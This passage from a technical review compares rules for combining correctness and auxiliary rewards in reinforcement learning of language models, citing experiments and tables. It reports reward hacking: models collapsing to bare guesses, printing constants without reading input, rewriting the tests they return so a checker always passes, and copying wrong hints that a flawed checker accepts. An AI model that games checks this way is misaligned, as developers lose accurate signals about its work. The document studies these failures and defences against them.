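Applying this to the example's average rewards, with the plain sum and the 50/45/5 start, gives about 79% attempts and 21% shortcuts at β = 0.1, but 99.9% shortcuts at β = 0.01. A strong enough penalty can therefore preserve an initial preference for real attempts, but it also limits useful learning. In Li, Woo and colleagues' training runs, a β of 0.01 didn't prevent the collapse, and a β of 1 left accuracy close to its starting value.

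The KL penalty also does little to prevent shortcuts that change only a little text. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) analyzes a reward for agreeing with the majority of sampled answers. A model can earn most of this reward by changing only its final answer. This increases the KL penalty only slightly, because the penalty is summed over tokens and the reasoning stays the same.

### Sampling and shared parameters

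Real training uses a few sampled answers instead of applying the average update, so chance can affect which behavior it converges to. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) proves that some algorithms can draw an inferior action so many times in a row that they never try the others again. Ordinary policy gradient with one logit per action doesn't have this problem. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends that result to policies whose actions share parameters, but only under additional assumptions. Li, Woo and colleagues tested sampled groups only at ρ = 1 and η = 0, where the two actions tie. All 300 runs moved toward the initially more likely action, as they would under the average update.

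A bigger simplification is that the theoretical model includes only one training problem. A language model uses the same parameters for every problem, so what it learns on one affects the others. Li, Pandey and Chen measured this effect with a small transformer trained on 64 multiplication problems. Their checker accepted the right answer and one chosen wrong answer per problem. Before training, 12.8% of the accepted answers were wrong. This share fell to 2.5% when every problem had a different accepted wrong answer, but rose to 16.0% when all the problems had the same one. Giving each problem its own copy of the parameters removed nearly all of this difference.

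The rise to 16.0% is within the noise, and much of it comes from a single collapsed run. But at three times the learning rate, the share rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points. This happens because each problem changes the probability of a wrong answer everywhere, raising it if the problem accepts that answer and lowering it if the problem rejects it.

A brevity bonus that doesn't depend on correctness resembles the shared wrong answer, because a guess with no reasoning earns it on every problem. If the bonus is gated on correctness, the guess earns a reward only on the few problems where it happens to be right. Shared parameters probably strengthen both theorems for this kind of shortcut, but the experiment didn't test this because it had no auxiliary reward.

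### Choosing the reward to gate on

A gate requires the developer to decide which reward comes first. The choice is usually obvious, but Li, Woo and colleagues propose a way to make it automatically, which they call anchor election. They train a separate copy of the starting model on each reward alone for 300 steps, measure how far each copy has moved, and gate on the reward whose copy moved least. They then discard the copies and train from the starting model.

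Their measure is the reverse KL divergence per token. It averages, over text the trained copy writes, the log of how much more likely training has made that text. The idea is that a shortcut such as always giving the same answer is very rare in the starting model, so a copy that adopts it scores high. The forward KL averages over text from the starting model, so it mostly misses such shortcuts. If a copy mixes a new behavior into 5% of its answers and otherwise stays the same, the forward KL is at most 0.051, however strange the behavior is.

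The paper tested four auxiliary rewards, each paired with correctness, for answers under 200 tokens, negative final answers, programs that run in under 60 milliseconds, and programs that exit in under 3 milliseconds.

| Model | Auxiliary reward | Drift, auxiliary | Drift, correctness | Ratio | Ratio with forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Short answer | 3.47 | 0.29 | 12.0 | 1.0 |
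| Qwen3-1.7B | Negative answer | 4.25 | 0.18 | 23.4 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Under 60 ms | 0.82 | 0.069 | 11.9 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Under 3 ms | 1.11 | 0.069 | 16.2 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Short answer | 4.18 | 1.01 | 4.2 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Negative answer | 1.46 | 0.52 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Under 60 ms | 0.69 | 0.040 | 17.3 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | Under 3 ms | 0.82 | 0.040 | 20.6 | 13.2 |

Correctness drifted least in all eight cases, so the method always chose it. However, the margin was sometimes narrow, with a smallest ratio of only 2.8. The drift for correctness also varied between settings that used the same correctness reward. On Qwen3-4B, it was 1.01 in one mathematics setting and 0.52 in the other.

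The method's choice also depends heavily on dividing drift by answer length. Li, Woo and colleagues mention that a copy trained on an auxiliary reward may end up writing nine tokens, while one trained on correctness still writes hundreds. For the 1.7B model, total drift per answer would be about 31 for brevity at nine tokens and 58 for correctness at 200 tokens, so without the division the method would have chosen brevity.

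Low drift is also not evidence that a reward is right. In the three-action model, a fully trained copy has a drift of −log(starting probability of the action it learned). With the 50/45/5 start, that is 0.80 for the attempt and 3.00 for the shortcut. If the starting model took the shortcut 45% of the time and attempted 5% of the time, the two drifts would swap and the method would choose the auxiliary reward. A reward for something the model already does, such as writing in English, would produce almost no drift. A broken checker that scores every answer 0 would produce none, because it would never cause an update. Li, Woo and colleagues acknowledge that low drift doesn't guarantee agreement with the true reward, and they assume that at least one of the rewards has no rare shortcut.

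*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves a more general limit. Suppose a checker accepts the same answers in two cases, one where all of them are correct and one where some are wrong. Training is identical in both cases, including the model's probabilities and gradients, so no measurement computed from the training record, including drift, can distinguish them. The paper proposes having someone audit a sample of the accepted answers for correctness, which adds information that the reward doesn't contain.

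## Controlled experiments: changing the combination rule

Researchers can test the theory directly by changing only the rule that combines the rewards, keeping the model, problems and number of training steps fixed, and comparing the trained models. Li, Woo and colleagues ran the largest such comparison, on Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B. Each mathematics run lasted 500 steps on hard problems, with a limit of 512 tokens per answer. The team then sampled four answers to each of 1,498 held-out problems.

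### A brevity bonus under different rules

The runs in this table used the same two rewards, one for a right answer and one for an answer under 200 tokens. The gate had λ = 1.

| Rule | 1.7B: pass@4 | Mean tokens | Right and short | 4B: pass@4 | Mean tokens | Right and short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.0% | 479 | 0.6% | 7.6% | 497 | 0.3% |
| Correctness only | 48.1% | 328 | 4.3% | 63.4% | 310 | 11.8% |
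| Sum | 13.8% | 9 | 11.9% | 22.0% | 9 | 20.7% |
| Sum, no division by standard deviation | 17.4% | 29 | 14.4% | 21.2% | 9 | 19.6% |
| Each reward normalized separately | 15.1% | 9 | 13.7% | 21.7% | 9 | 20.2% |
| AND rule | 14.2% | 9 | 12.5% | 21.9% | 9 | 20.5% |
| Gate | 45.3% | 220 | 16.4% | 58.1% | 175 | 33.2% |

A nine-token response has room only for a boxed number. The 4B model's guesses without reasoning are right about a fifth of the time, so its pass@4 stays above zero. A weighted sum with 90% of the weight on correctness collapsed here too.

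These are mostly single runs, but the grid includes an accidental repeat of the sum, because one of the other rules becomes identical to it after GRPO's normalization. That rule's final accuracy was within a percentage point of the sum's in all four mathematics settings.

Training on the sum collapsed into bare guesses because of a fault in the reward, not a failure of optimization. On the 4B model, these guesses average 0.21 for correctness and 1.00 for brevity, a total of 1.21. Under the same sum, the model trained with the gate would average 1.14, and the one trained on correctness alone would average 0.70.

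The AND rule failed in a different way, because training didn't find the behavior that the rule rewards most. The 4B model trained on it gave answers that were both right and short 20.5% of the time, while the gated model, trained on a different reward, did so 33.2% of the time. This is probably because long right answers earned nothing under the AND rule, so the model never practiced the reasoning it would have had to compress, whereas a bare guess needs no practice. At the start, only 0.3% of its answers were right and short, so only about one in forty groups of eight answers would contain anything to reinforce. The gate rewards long right answers from the beginning, and the model can shorten them later.

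The gate reduces accuracy more than pass@4 suggests. On single answers, the gated 4B model was right 43.8% of the time, against 50.3% for the model trained on correctness alone. Short wrong answers made up 37% of the gated model's output, compared with 8% for the other model. The gate never reinforces such answers, so the model presumably learned to be brief on problems it could solve and then did the same on problems it couldn't.

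Another run in the grid suggests that a collapse is hard to reverse. In this run, the weight on brevity rose while fewer than half of the answers were short and fell once more than half were. After the 4B model passed that mark, the weight dropped to zero within about 20 steps, leaving correctness as the only reward. The model still ended at nine tokens per answer and a pass@4 of 22.2%, probably because by then it wrote no long answers for the correctness reward to reinforce.

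### Negative answers and fast programs

A short response can still be correct. Li, Woo and colleagues also tested a bonus that usually conflicts with correctness. It rewarded any negative final answer, although the correct answer is negative for only about 5% of the problems.

For programming, the researchers rewarded code that passed all its tests and added a bonus for running in under 60 milliseconds or, in separate training runs, under 3 milliseconds. Some correct programs finish within 60 milliseconds, but none finishes within 3, because the researchers kept only problems with a large test input that takes their reference solution at least 10 milliseconds. The table gives pass@4.

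| Auxiliary reward | Model | Before training | Correctness only | Sum | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative answer | 1.7B | 14.0% | 48.1% | 2.6% | 49.4% |
| Negative answer | 4B | 7.6% | 63.4% | 4.1% | 63.2% |
| Under 60 ms | 1.7B | 17.6% | 32.5% | 9.6% | 35.5% |
| Under 60 ms | 4B | 45.9% | 59.3% | 35.0% | 59.5% |
| Under 3 ms | 1.7B | 17.6% | 32.5% | 0.0% | 33.5% |
| Under 3 ms | 4B | 45.9% | 59.3% | 10.8% | 58.5% |

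In every row, training on the sum left the model worse than it started. The gated models scored within about three points of those trained on correctness alone, which is hardly more than noise with 185 held-out programming problems.

With the gate, the 60-millisecond bonus produced modest gains. On the 4B model, average running time fell from 486 to 434 milliseconds, and the share of programs that were correct and faster than the reference solution rose from 16.4% to 21.5%. On the 1.7B model, running time fell by a similar amount, but that share didn't rise (9.9% against 10.3%). In one published example, the gated model replaced a slow nested loop with a single pass over the data, which is the kind of improvement the bonus was meant to reward. The model trained on the sum printed a constant without reading the input.

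Under the AND rule, the 1.7B model ended at 38.7%, below correctness alone but far from collapse, while the 4B model fell to 5.1% and gave negative answers 76% of the time. Every answer to a problem with a positive solution scores 0 under this rule, so the model learns only from the 5% of problems where the right answer is negative. Putting a minus sign in front of the answer helps on those problems, and training on the other problems never discourages it. This habit seems to have taken over in the 4B model but not in the 1.7B model.

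Summing the rewards worked less well when more rewards were added. With rewards for correctness, brevity and negative answers summed, both models' answers first became brief and then negative, and their accuracy on single answers fell below 2%. Gating both bonuses kept accuracy at 25.5% for the 1.7B model and 45.2% for the 4B model, compared with 31.0% and 50.3% when correctness was the only reward.

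### Larger models and another family

The contrast between the gate and the sum is weaker on Meta's Llama models. Li, Woo and colleagues trained the 3B and 8B versions on easier problems, with a bonus for answers under 128 tokens. Correctness alone gave 76.6% accuracy on both. The gate gave 65.7% on the 3B model and 62.7% on the 8B model. With the sum, accuracy collapsed on the 3B model but stayed between 55% and 62% on the 8B model, which learned to reason within 128 tokens. The gate's lead on the 8B model may therefore have been tiny, and both rules were far less accurate than correctness alone. With the bonus for negative answers, the earlier contrast returned. The sum fell below 7% on both models, while the gate matched correctness alone.

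The largest model tested was a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3, with a limit of 4,096 tokens and a brevity bonus for answers under 512 tokens. Under the sum, its median answer dropped from 586 tokens to 9 early on, then recovered and kept oscillating. The sum finished at 57.9% accuracy, compared with 66.3% for the gate and 70.8% for correctness alone. The negative-answer run is more worrying because the sum kept pace with correctness alone for most of training before accuracy collapsed to 4.4%. A shorter run would have missed the collapse.

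It is unclear how much of this carries over to a frontier model. A stronger model fails less often when it makes a real attempt, which removes most of the shortcut's advantage, and it may be able to fit a proper solution within the limit. The auxiliary rewards were also artificial. Nobody wants negative answers for their own sake, and few developers would limit answers to 200 tokens on hard mathematics. Such rewards are useful for exposing a bad incentive, but they don't show how often an ordinary bonus for style or length will cause problems.

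### Accuracy gains without a correctness reward

For the 4B model, comparing the trained model only with its starting point is misleading. Summing the rewards raised pass@4 from 7.6% to 22.0%, even though it destroyed the model's reasoning. The starting model's answers averaged 497 tokens under a limit of 512, so it mostly ran out of tokens, and even guessing without reasoning was an improvement.

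Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with no correctness reward. Early in training, a format reward alone raised accuracy about as much as a correctness reward did. With a length reward added, the model reached 40.0% on the 2024 AIME and in some settings beat one trained with a correctness reward. This result seems to contradict the rest of the evidence, because it suggests that correctness may not need protecting from auxiliary rewards.

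In the later paper *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on several rewards that carry little or no information about correctness. Its score on MATH-500 rose by 13.8 points with a format reward and 21.4 points with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct labels. The same rewards often gave no gain on Llama and OLMo models. Shao, Li and colleagues conclude that training brings out habits Qwen models learned in pretraining, such as working through a problem in code. A rise in accuracy on these models is therefore poor evidence that they learned anything about solving problems from the reward. It also gives little indication of how long the rise would last, since a format reward scores right and wrong answers the same when they share a format.

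### A looser length limit

Liu and colleagues tested a milder version of the brevity bonus. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, a small reasoning model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs, for 500 steps on competition problems. In the first set of runs, an answer got 1 point for being right and 1 point for staying within 4,000 tokens. In the second set, only right answers could earn the length point. They tried both reward rules with ordinary GRPO and with GDPO, their method of normalizing each reward separately.

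| Test | Before training | GRPO, sum | GRPO, gate | GDPO, sum | GDPO, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.3% | 53.1% | 57.7% |
| MATH | 93.6% | 94.1% | 93.2% | 93.9% | 93.9% |
| AMC | 82.9% | 83.8% | 82.9% | 84.0% | 85.9% |
| Minerva | 49.8% | 53.2% | 53.2% | 53.8% | 53.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 58.2% | 60.2% | 59.1% | 59.7% | 60.8% |
| Average of the five | 68.0% | 68.3% | 68.3% | 68.9% | 70.3% |
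| AIME answers over 4,000 tokens | 85.6% | 2.1% | 29.2% | 0.2% | 12.3% |

The gate raised AIME accuracy under both methods. Under GRPO, however, it lowered accuracy on three of the other tests and left the average unchanged, and Liu and colleagues see no meaningful gain from it. The AIME has only 30 problems, so 3.1 points is about one problem, even with 16 answers to each. The improvement under GDPO is more convincing because the average also rose, by 1.4 points.

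The clearer effect is on length. With the gate, many more AIME answers exceeded the limit, as one would expect when hard problems produce few right answers and wrong ones earn nothing for being short. This is a real drawback for developers who need the limit to control costs. Under the sum, the model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, and its correctness reward dropped before recovering. With the gate, the early drop in correctness reward was slight.

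None of these runs had anything like the nine-token collapse, even though the sum gave both rewards equal weight. But on the 1.5-billion-parameter version, training with GRPO on the sum lowered AIME accuracy from 29.8% to 23.1%, and the correctness reward began to decline after 400 steps. With GDPO on the same sum, accuracy was 29.4%.

In a programming experiment in the same paper, an ungated bonus created no shortcut. Liu and colleagues combined the share of tests passed with a gated length reward, then added a point for code that runs without errors, whether or not it solves the problem. In principle, a program that does nothing would earn that point. Under GRPO, pass rates still rose on three of four benchmarks and fell by 0.7 percentage points on the other. Under GDPO, they fell on all four, by between 0.2 and 3.3 percentage points. Crashing code rarely passes its tests, so avoiding crashes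 is mostly a step toward solving the problem, much like putting an answer inside the required tags.

### Separate normalization in the two studies

Normalizing each reward separately worked better than the plain sum in Liu and colleagues' runs, but both methods collapsed in Li, Woo and colleagues' grid of experiments. The two setups differ in several ways.

| | Liu and colleagues | Li, Woo and colleagues |
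|---|---|---|
| Length limit for the bonus | 4,000 tokens | 200 tokens |
| Longest answer allowed in training | 8,000 tokens | 512 tokens |
| Starting model's answers within the bonus limit | 74% on MATH, 14% on AIME | 1% to 2% |
| Method | GDPO | MO-GRPO |
| Result with the plain sum | 50.2% on AIME (7B) | 22.0% pass@4 (4B) |
| Result with separate normalization | 53.1% on AIME (7B) | 21.7% pass@4 (4B) |

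The results conflict less than they seem to. In both studies, separate normalization produced results close to those of the plain sum, somewhat better where the sum worked tolerably and no better where it collapsed. Liu and colleagues' strongest evidence comes from tool calling, where they repeated each run five times. GDPO raised the average accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 30.2% to 32.8%, and the share of correctly formatted outputs from 76% to 81%. This is a useful improvement in a setting where the plain sum had not led the model to learn a shortcut.

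The choice of algorithm probably doesn't explain the collapse. GDPO's extra step divides all the advantages in a batch by the same number, which changes the size of the update but not its direction.

The length limit is a better explanation. In a pilot experiment, *Your Models Have Thought Enough* cut off the same 7B model's reasoning partway through and made it answer immediately. The model kept over 90% of its correct answers on MATH-500 with the first three quarters of its reasoning, roughly 75% with the first half, and nearly 50% with the first quarter. Its full reasoning averaged about 2,400 tokens. A limit of 200 would remove more than 90% of the average solution, while a limit of 4,000 leaves room for most of these problems, so real attempts can earn the bonus too and guessing loses its main advantage.

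Filtering may also have helped. Liu and colleagues used dynamic sampling, a technique from DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO. DAPO's version discards groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong. If they used that version, they removed the all-wrong groups, where the brevity bonus does the most damage. Li, Woo and colleagues describe no such filter. The decisive experiment would be to run GDPO with a 200-token limit or MO-GRPO with a 4,000-token limit, but neither paper includes it.

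### Products, and penalties on right answers only

Li, Lou and colleagues compared their product rule, GR3, with sums at several weights. At every weight, the sum shortened answers quickly but the task reward fell, while with the product it kept improving. They also tried Kimi k1.5's partially gated rule, but training collapsed and they left out its scores. The collapse is consistent with the rule's low guessing threshold.

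Their main experiment compares GR3 with GRPO on correctness alone, starting from the same 7B model that Liu and colleagues used.

| Test | Before training | GRPO, correctness only | GR3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 52.4% (13,213 tokens) | 57.1% (11,079) | 60.1% (7,923) |
| AIME 2025 | 39.4% (14,032) | 44.7% (12,540) | 46.9% (8,582) |
| AMC 2023 | 89.8% (6,385) | 90.3% (7,256) | 93.0% (3,090) |
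| MATH-500 | 92.1% (3,994) | 92.1% (5,006) | 94.0% (1,764) |

So a length reward can improve accuracy as well as save tokens. Li, Lou and colleagues suggest that shorter answers concentrate the learning signal on the steps that matter instead of spreading it over many tokens that contribute little. On MATH-500, training on correctness alone made answers a quarter longer but no more accurate, so at least some of the extra length was unnecessary. GR3 was not more accurate on every benchmark. On one programming benchmark, it scored 41.6% against 42.4% for GRPO, with about 30% fewer tokens.

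The paper also compares GR3 with published models that other groups trained for brevity. GR3 is more accurate than all of them, but those groups used different training data and had different goals, so the comparison is weak evidence about combination rules.

A more informative test used Arora and Zanette's penalty, which applies only to correct answers. Each of the four runs below trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 800 steps.

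| Method | AIME 2024 | Tokens | MATH-500 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, correctness only | 41.0% | 12,885 | 87.2% | 5,788 |
| Penalty on right answers, weight 0.01 | 41.4% | 9,544 | 76.0% | 1,349 |
| Penalty on right answers, weight 0.2 | 41.3% | 10,412 | 60.5% | 1,265 |
| GR3 | 44.0% | 8,760 | 88.7% | 2,405 |

This is the strongest evidence that restricting a length term to correct answers doesn't by itself protect accuracy. The penalty never rewarded a wrong answer, yet training with it lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 83.9% to 60.5%. Accuracy fell only on this easier test. In one example, the model had to rotate the complex number 7 + 2i by 90 degrees. It wrote a single garbled line of trigonometry and answered −2i instead of −2 + 7i.

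Li, Lou and colleagues blame how the penalty measures length. Arora and Zanette measure it in standard deviations from the group's average, so if the model always answers an easy problem at about the same length, the penalty for a few extra tokens is as large as the penalty for thousands on a hard problem. GR3 measures length relative to the group's average, which, unlike the standard deviation, doesn't shrink toward zero as answers become similar in length.

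The explanation is plausible but incomplete. In groups where every answer is correct, GRPO's own normalization has the same effect on any length reward, and GR3 avoids this only because it drops those groups. If the runs with Arora and Zanette's penalty kept them, dropping them could account for much of the difference. The token counts support this, since a weight of 0.01 shortened MATH-500 answers nearly as much as a weight twenty times larger. This would be expected if most of the pressure to shorten answers came from the all-correct groups, where normalization cancels the weight.

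*Your Models Have Thought Enough* showed that a length reward works better when only correct answers can earn it than when all answers can. Its reward gives the most to the shortest correct answer in a group and a fixed minimum to the longest correct one. Wrong answers get no length reward, but any answer can earn a separate point for format.

The paper also notes that a gated bonus for short correct answers can work only if the model writes some. Out of 500 answers to one mathematics problem, hardly any from the 7B model were under 1,000 tokens. The method therefore creates short answers by stopping the model partway through its reasoning and telling it to answer, then includes the results in training. On OlympiadBench, the full method raised a 1.5B model's accuracy by 4.6% and shortened its responses by 46.3%, though that result reflects the combined effect of the reward and the added short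 answers.

Gates work less well when the task reward isn't simply right or wrong. Li, Lou and colleagues tried several quality thresholds for chat responses, applying a length penalty only to responses above the threshold. Every version earned less task reward than plain GRPO, and the responses became shorter than those of the starting model. They attribute this to the sudden drop in reward at the threshold. Multiplying the task reward by the length term instead matched plain GRPO.

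### Learned rewards for steps and style

Length is easy to measure, but rewards for reasoning quality or style usually come from another model, which creates new ways to earn the reward without improving either.

*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) added scores from learned reward models to a reward for correct answers. The scores worked well for picking the best of several finished answers, but they often didn't help as training rewards, and step-by-step scores could make training collapse. The model learned to repeat correct but unnecessary steps because each one added a little reward. The sum of step rewards has no upper limit, so even a small reward per step can eventually outweigh the reward for a correct answer.

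They proposed two repairs. One caps each step's score so that good steps get at most zero and bad steps get a negative score, which means adding steps can't raise the total. The other gives each step its own score minus the next step's, and the last step keeps its full score. If the scores are 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7, the steps get −0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. The total is 0.8, the score of the first step, and adding more steps after it doesn't change the total because the intermediate terms cancel, as in potential-based shaping. Both repairs improved training in their experiments on models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, even though the step scores were still added to the success reward. When rewards accumulate, bounding the total can matter as much as gating it.

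Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, used a product instead. Their method, VARL, trains a second model, the discriminator, to tell human demonstrations from the first model's outputs. The discriminator estimates the probability D that an output came from the demonstrations. The reward is C·D, so a wrong answer gets no reward, even if it looks human-written. They compared this with the sum C + D on two tasks.

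The first task was fixing bugs in short Python programs. A 7-billion-parameter model trained only to pass the tests tended to rewrite the whole program, even though it was prompted not to. VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65% while keeping edits about as small as human ones. Adding the rewards worked about as well as multiplying them. Small edits don't conflict with working fixes, and human-looking code that fails its tests is no easier to write than human-looking code that passes.

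In the other task, countdown code, the model must combine three or four numbers to reach a target and return two files, its solution and the unchanged tests. But the checker runs whatever tests the model returns, so a model that rewrites them passes every time. A 3-billion-parameter model trained only on the checker's result quickly learned to do this and stopped doing the arithmetic. A penalty for drifting from the starting model left the cheating rate above 96% at the strengths tested. VARL cut the rate to 1% and raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%. On this task, the sum did much worse than the product.

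Some arithmetic explains the difference. Suppose the discriminator has learned to recognize rewritten tests, so D is about 0 for them, but can't tell honest attempts from demonstrations, so D is 0.5 for both. Suppose also that the model starts with 20% accuracy.

| Rule | Rewriting the tests | Honest attempt, right 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Sum, C + D | 1 | 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 |
| Gate, C(1 + λD) with λ = 1 | 1 | 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3 |
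| Product, C·D | 0 | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 |

Cheating earns more reward than answering honestly under the sum until honest accuracy passes 50%. Its advantage is even larger under an ordinary gate, which would need a λ above 8 to reward honest answering more. Only the product removes the reward for a passing answer that the discriminator rejects.

Damani and colleagues describe their rule as a gate that puts correctness first, but on countdown code it works because a low auxiliary score can take reward away from an answer the checker accepts. It is therefore a soft version of the AND rule, which failed badly when the auxiliary reward was for brevity. Their rule is safe here because an answer can both resemble a demonstration and solve the problem, and because the model had already trained on demonstrations and could produce such answers from the start.

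The demonstrations needn't be perfect, since 10% of those for countdown code contained the same cheat. During training, VARL's model also began to cheat around step 30 and then stopped. The researchers think that once cheating became common, the discriminator learned to treat it as a sign that the model had produced the answer. This result is encouraging, but it depends on the discriminator keeping up with the model as it changes. The researchers report that this kind of training is prone to instability and don't claim it will always prevent cheating.

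### When the checker is wrong

Every gate relies on the checker's verdict being correct. Li, Woo and colleagues' grid included a bonus for negative answers that imitated a flaw in a grader. Their gate blocked the bonus completely, but the bonus was part of the auxiliary reward, and no gate can block the same flaw in the correctness reward.

Moya and colleagues measured how inaccurate a model can become when trained with a flawed correctness reward. Their task is to replace a string of digits according to given rules, and their checker tests only the last two digits of the result. Each prompt includes a hint whose last two digits are right and whose earlier digits are wrong, so copying the hint always passes. They first taught a half-billion-parameter model to produce a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and failures, then trained it with GRPO for 20 rounds. By the end, the checker accepted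 99.4% of its answers to new problems, but only 2.2% were correct.

The experiment had no auxiliary reward, so applying its result to gates requires a small inference. If a developer had added a gated bonus for brevity, an answer copied from the hint would have passed the gate and received the bonus. If copying also takes less text than working out the digits, it would have received a larger bonus. On a graph of training reward, the run would appear to succeed at both correctness and brevity.

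The task makes cheating unusually easy because the prompt supplies the wrong answer and the model has already practiced copying it. It also gives a clean test of the audits that Moya and colleagues propose. They adjusted each update to make the audited errors less likely, but removed the part of the adjustment that would have slowed the rise in acceptance, so the model couldn't avoid errors just by having fewer answers accepted. On new problems, 97.2% of answers were correct when every accepted answer was audited, and 95.2% when a quarter of them were.

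## Controlled experiments: weights, conditions and schedules

A developer who adds an auxiliary reward to the correctness reward can adjust the auxiliary reward's weight, λ. If a small enough λ kept correctness the priority, a gate would be unnecessary. The weight can also differ between problems or change during training. Several experiments bear on whether such tuning can replace a gate.

### Lowering the weight

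Liu and colleagues repeated their length experiment on DeepSeek-R1-7B, keeping the weight on correctness at 1 while lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.25. Each cell gives accuracy on the 2024 AIME, with the share of answers over the 4,000-token limit in brackets. Before training, accuracy was 55.4%, and 85.6% of answers exceeded the limit.

| Length weight | GRPO, sum | GDPO, sum | GRPO, gate | GDPO, gate |
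|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) | 53.3% (29.2%) | 57.7% (12.3%) |
| 0.75 | 51.2% (2.5%) | 54.4% (1.5%) | 55.5% (38.3%) | 56.0% (31.9%) |
| 0.5 | 52.1% (2.3%) | 53.8% (0.8%) | 56.5% (43.8%) | 57.7% (32.1%) |
| 0.25 | 53.3% (4.9%) | 54.7% (3.9%) | 56.8% (51.2%) | 57.7% (32.8%) |

With the summed reward, halving the weight hardly changed how many answers ran over the limit. The number rose clearly only when the weight was cut to 0.25. Liu and colleagues attribute this to staying under the limit being so much easier than solving the problem that the model learns it first at any of the higher weights.

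Normalization probably contributes too. Their settings filter groups by total reward, not by correctness, so a failed group with both short and long answers would have stayed in training. GRPO gives the short answers in such a group the same advantage at any weight. (This also makes filtering a less likely reason why these runs never collapsed to nine tokens.)

With the gate, more answers exceeded the limit each time the weight was lowered, as they should. Accuracy was also higher. All eight ungated runs ended below the starting model's AIME score, and seven of the eight gated runs ended above it. The margins are small for a test of 30 problems, but the averages over all five tests show the same pattern. The best ungated run averaged 69.3%, while every gated run averaged at least 70.0% except GRPO at weight 1, which averaged 68.3%.

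That exception is the run from which Liu and colleagues concluded that the gate does little for GRPO. At a weight of 0.5, gated GRPO averaged 70.4%, the same as gated GDPO at a weight of 1. So the gate also helped GRPO at the lower weight, though many more answers then exceeded the limit.

Li, Woo and colleagues tried smaller weights in settings where the plain sum fails. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with the bonus for negative answers at 10% to 50% of the total weight. A smaller share delayed the collapse, but every run ended with almost all answers negative and an accuracy of 2% to 3%. On Qwen3-4B, lowering the share to 10% prevented the collapse, but the same share failed when the bonus was for brevity.

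The table gives accuracy on single answers, including results for two rules that vary when the bonus applies. Rubric Dropout ignores the bonus in a randomly chosen half of the groups. The adaptive weight, described earlier, rises while fewer than half of the answers have the property and falls afterwards.

| Rule | 1.7B, brevity | 1.7B, negative | 4B, brevity | 4B, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
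| Correctness only | 31.0% | 31.0% | 50.3% | 50.3% |
| Sum, equal weights | 11.9% | 2.1% | 20.7% | 3.4% |
| Sum, 10% on the bonus | 15.5% | 2.7% | 20.0% | 49.2% |
| Rubric Dropout | 16.6% | 2.8% | 20.3% | 48.8% |
| Adaptive weight | 12.7% | 2.5% | 20.6% | 3.5% |
| Gate, λ = 1 | 28.2% | 31.4% | 43.8% | 51.0% |

Rubric Dropout gave almost the same results as the 10% weight, probably because both just weaken the pressure from the bonus.

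The collapses at 10% are odd because the shortcut earned much less reward than the behavior learned from correctness alone, whereas with equal weights the reward favored the shortcut. Under the 10% weighting, the 1.7B model trained on correctness alone would average 0.28 in the negative-answer setting, while the collapsed model averaged 0.12. For the 4B model with the brevity bonus, the figures are 0.47 and 0.28. The likely cause is again the failed groups, where a 10% bonus has the same effect as a 50% one.

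If that is right, a small weight might be safe with Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by the standard deviation. Li, Woo and colleagues tested Dr. GRPO only with equal weights, so this combination, the most promising way to replace the gate with a tuned weight, remains untested.

Even then, the right weight would depend on the problem. In their three-action simulation with η = 0.1, correctness needed about 1.1 times the weight of the auxiliary reward when ρ, the success rate of real attempts, was 0.9. It needed twice the weight at ρ = 0.5 and about 3.9 times at ρ = 0.3. Training sets contain problems of every difficulty, so the weight on correctness has to be high enough for the hardest ones.

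### Changing the weight behind a gate

A gated bonus is much less sensitive to its weight, λ. Li, Woo and colleagues varied λ from 0.25 to 4 on the 1.7B model with the brevity bonus. Accuracy stayed between 25.4% and 28.2%, with noise of about two points, and the share of answers that were both right and short stayed between 13% and 17%, so a large λ brought very little benefit. The main change was in answers that were short and wrong, which made up 30% to 39% of all answers at weights up to 1 and 45% at weights of 2 and 4.

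At λ = 4, the gated model averaged a reward of 0.91 because it had learned to give short right answers. Bare guesses, which are always short and right 11.9% of the time, would have averaged 0.60, and the model trained on correctness alone would have averaged 0.48. Guessing earns more than that model once λ exceeds about 2.5, so the payoffs suggest that the largest weight could have encouraged guessing. This threshold matters most when the model can't find short right answers.

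### A format reward that needs no gate

The best case for an ungated reward comes from Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Formulating Dynamic Programming Problems with Large Language Models*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to read a description of a multi-period decision, such as how much stock to order each week, and write a program that computes the best plan. The reward was a weighted average of a score for valid, executable code and a score for the right answer. The test set has 90 easy and 42 hard textbook problems.

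| Weight on format | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 40.0% | 21.4% | 34.1% |
| 0 | 46.7% | 31.0% | 41.7% |
| 0.05 | 61.1% | 33.3% | 52.3% |
| 0.2 | 66.7% | 40.5% | 58.3% |
| 0.3 | 62.2% | 35.7% | 53.8% |
| 0.5 | 53.3% | 38.1% | 48.5% |

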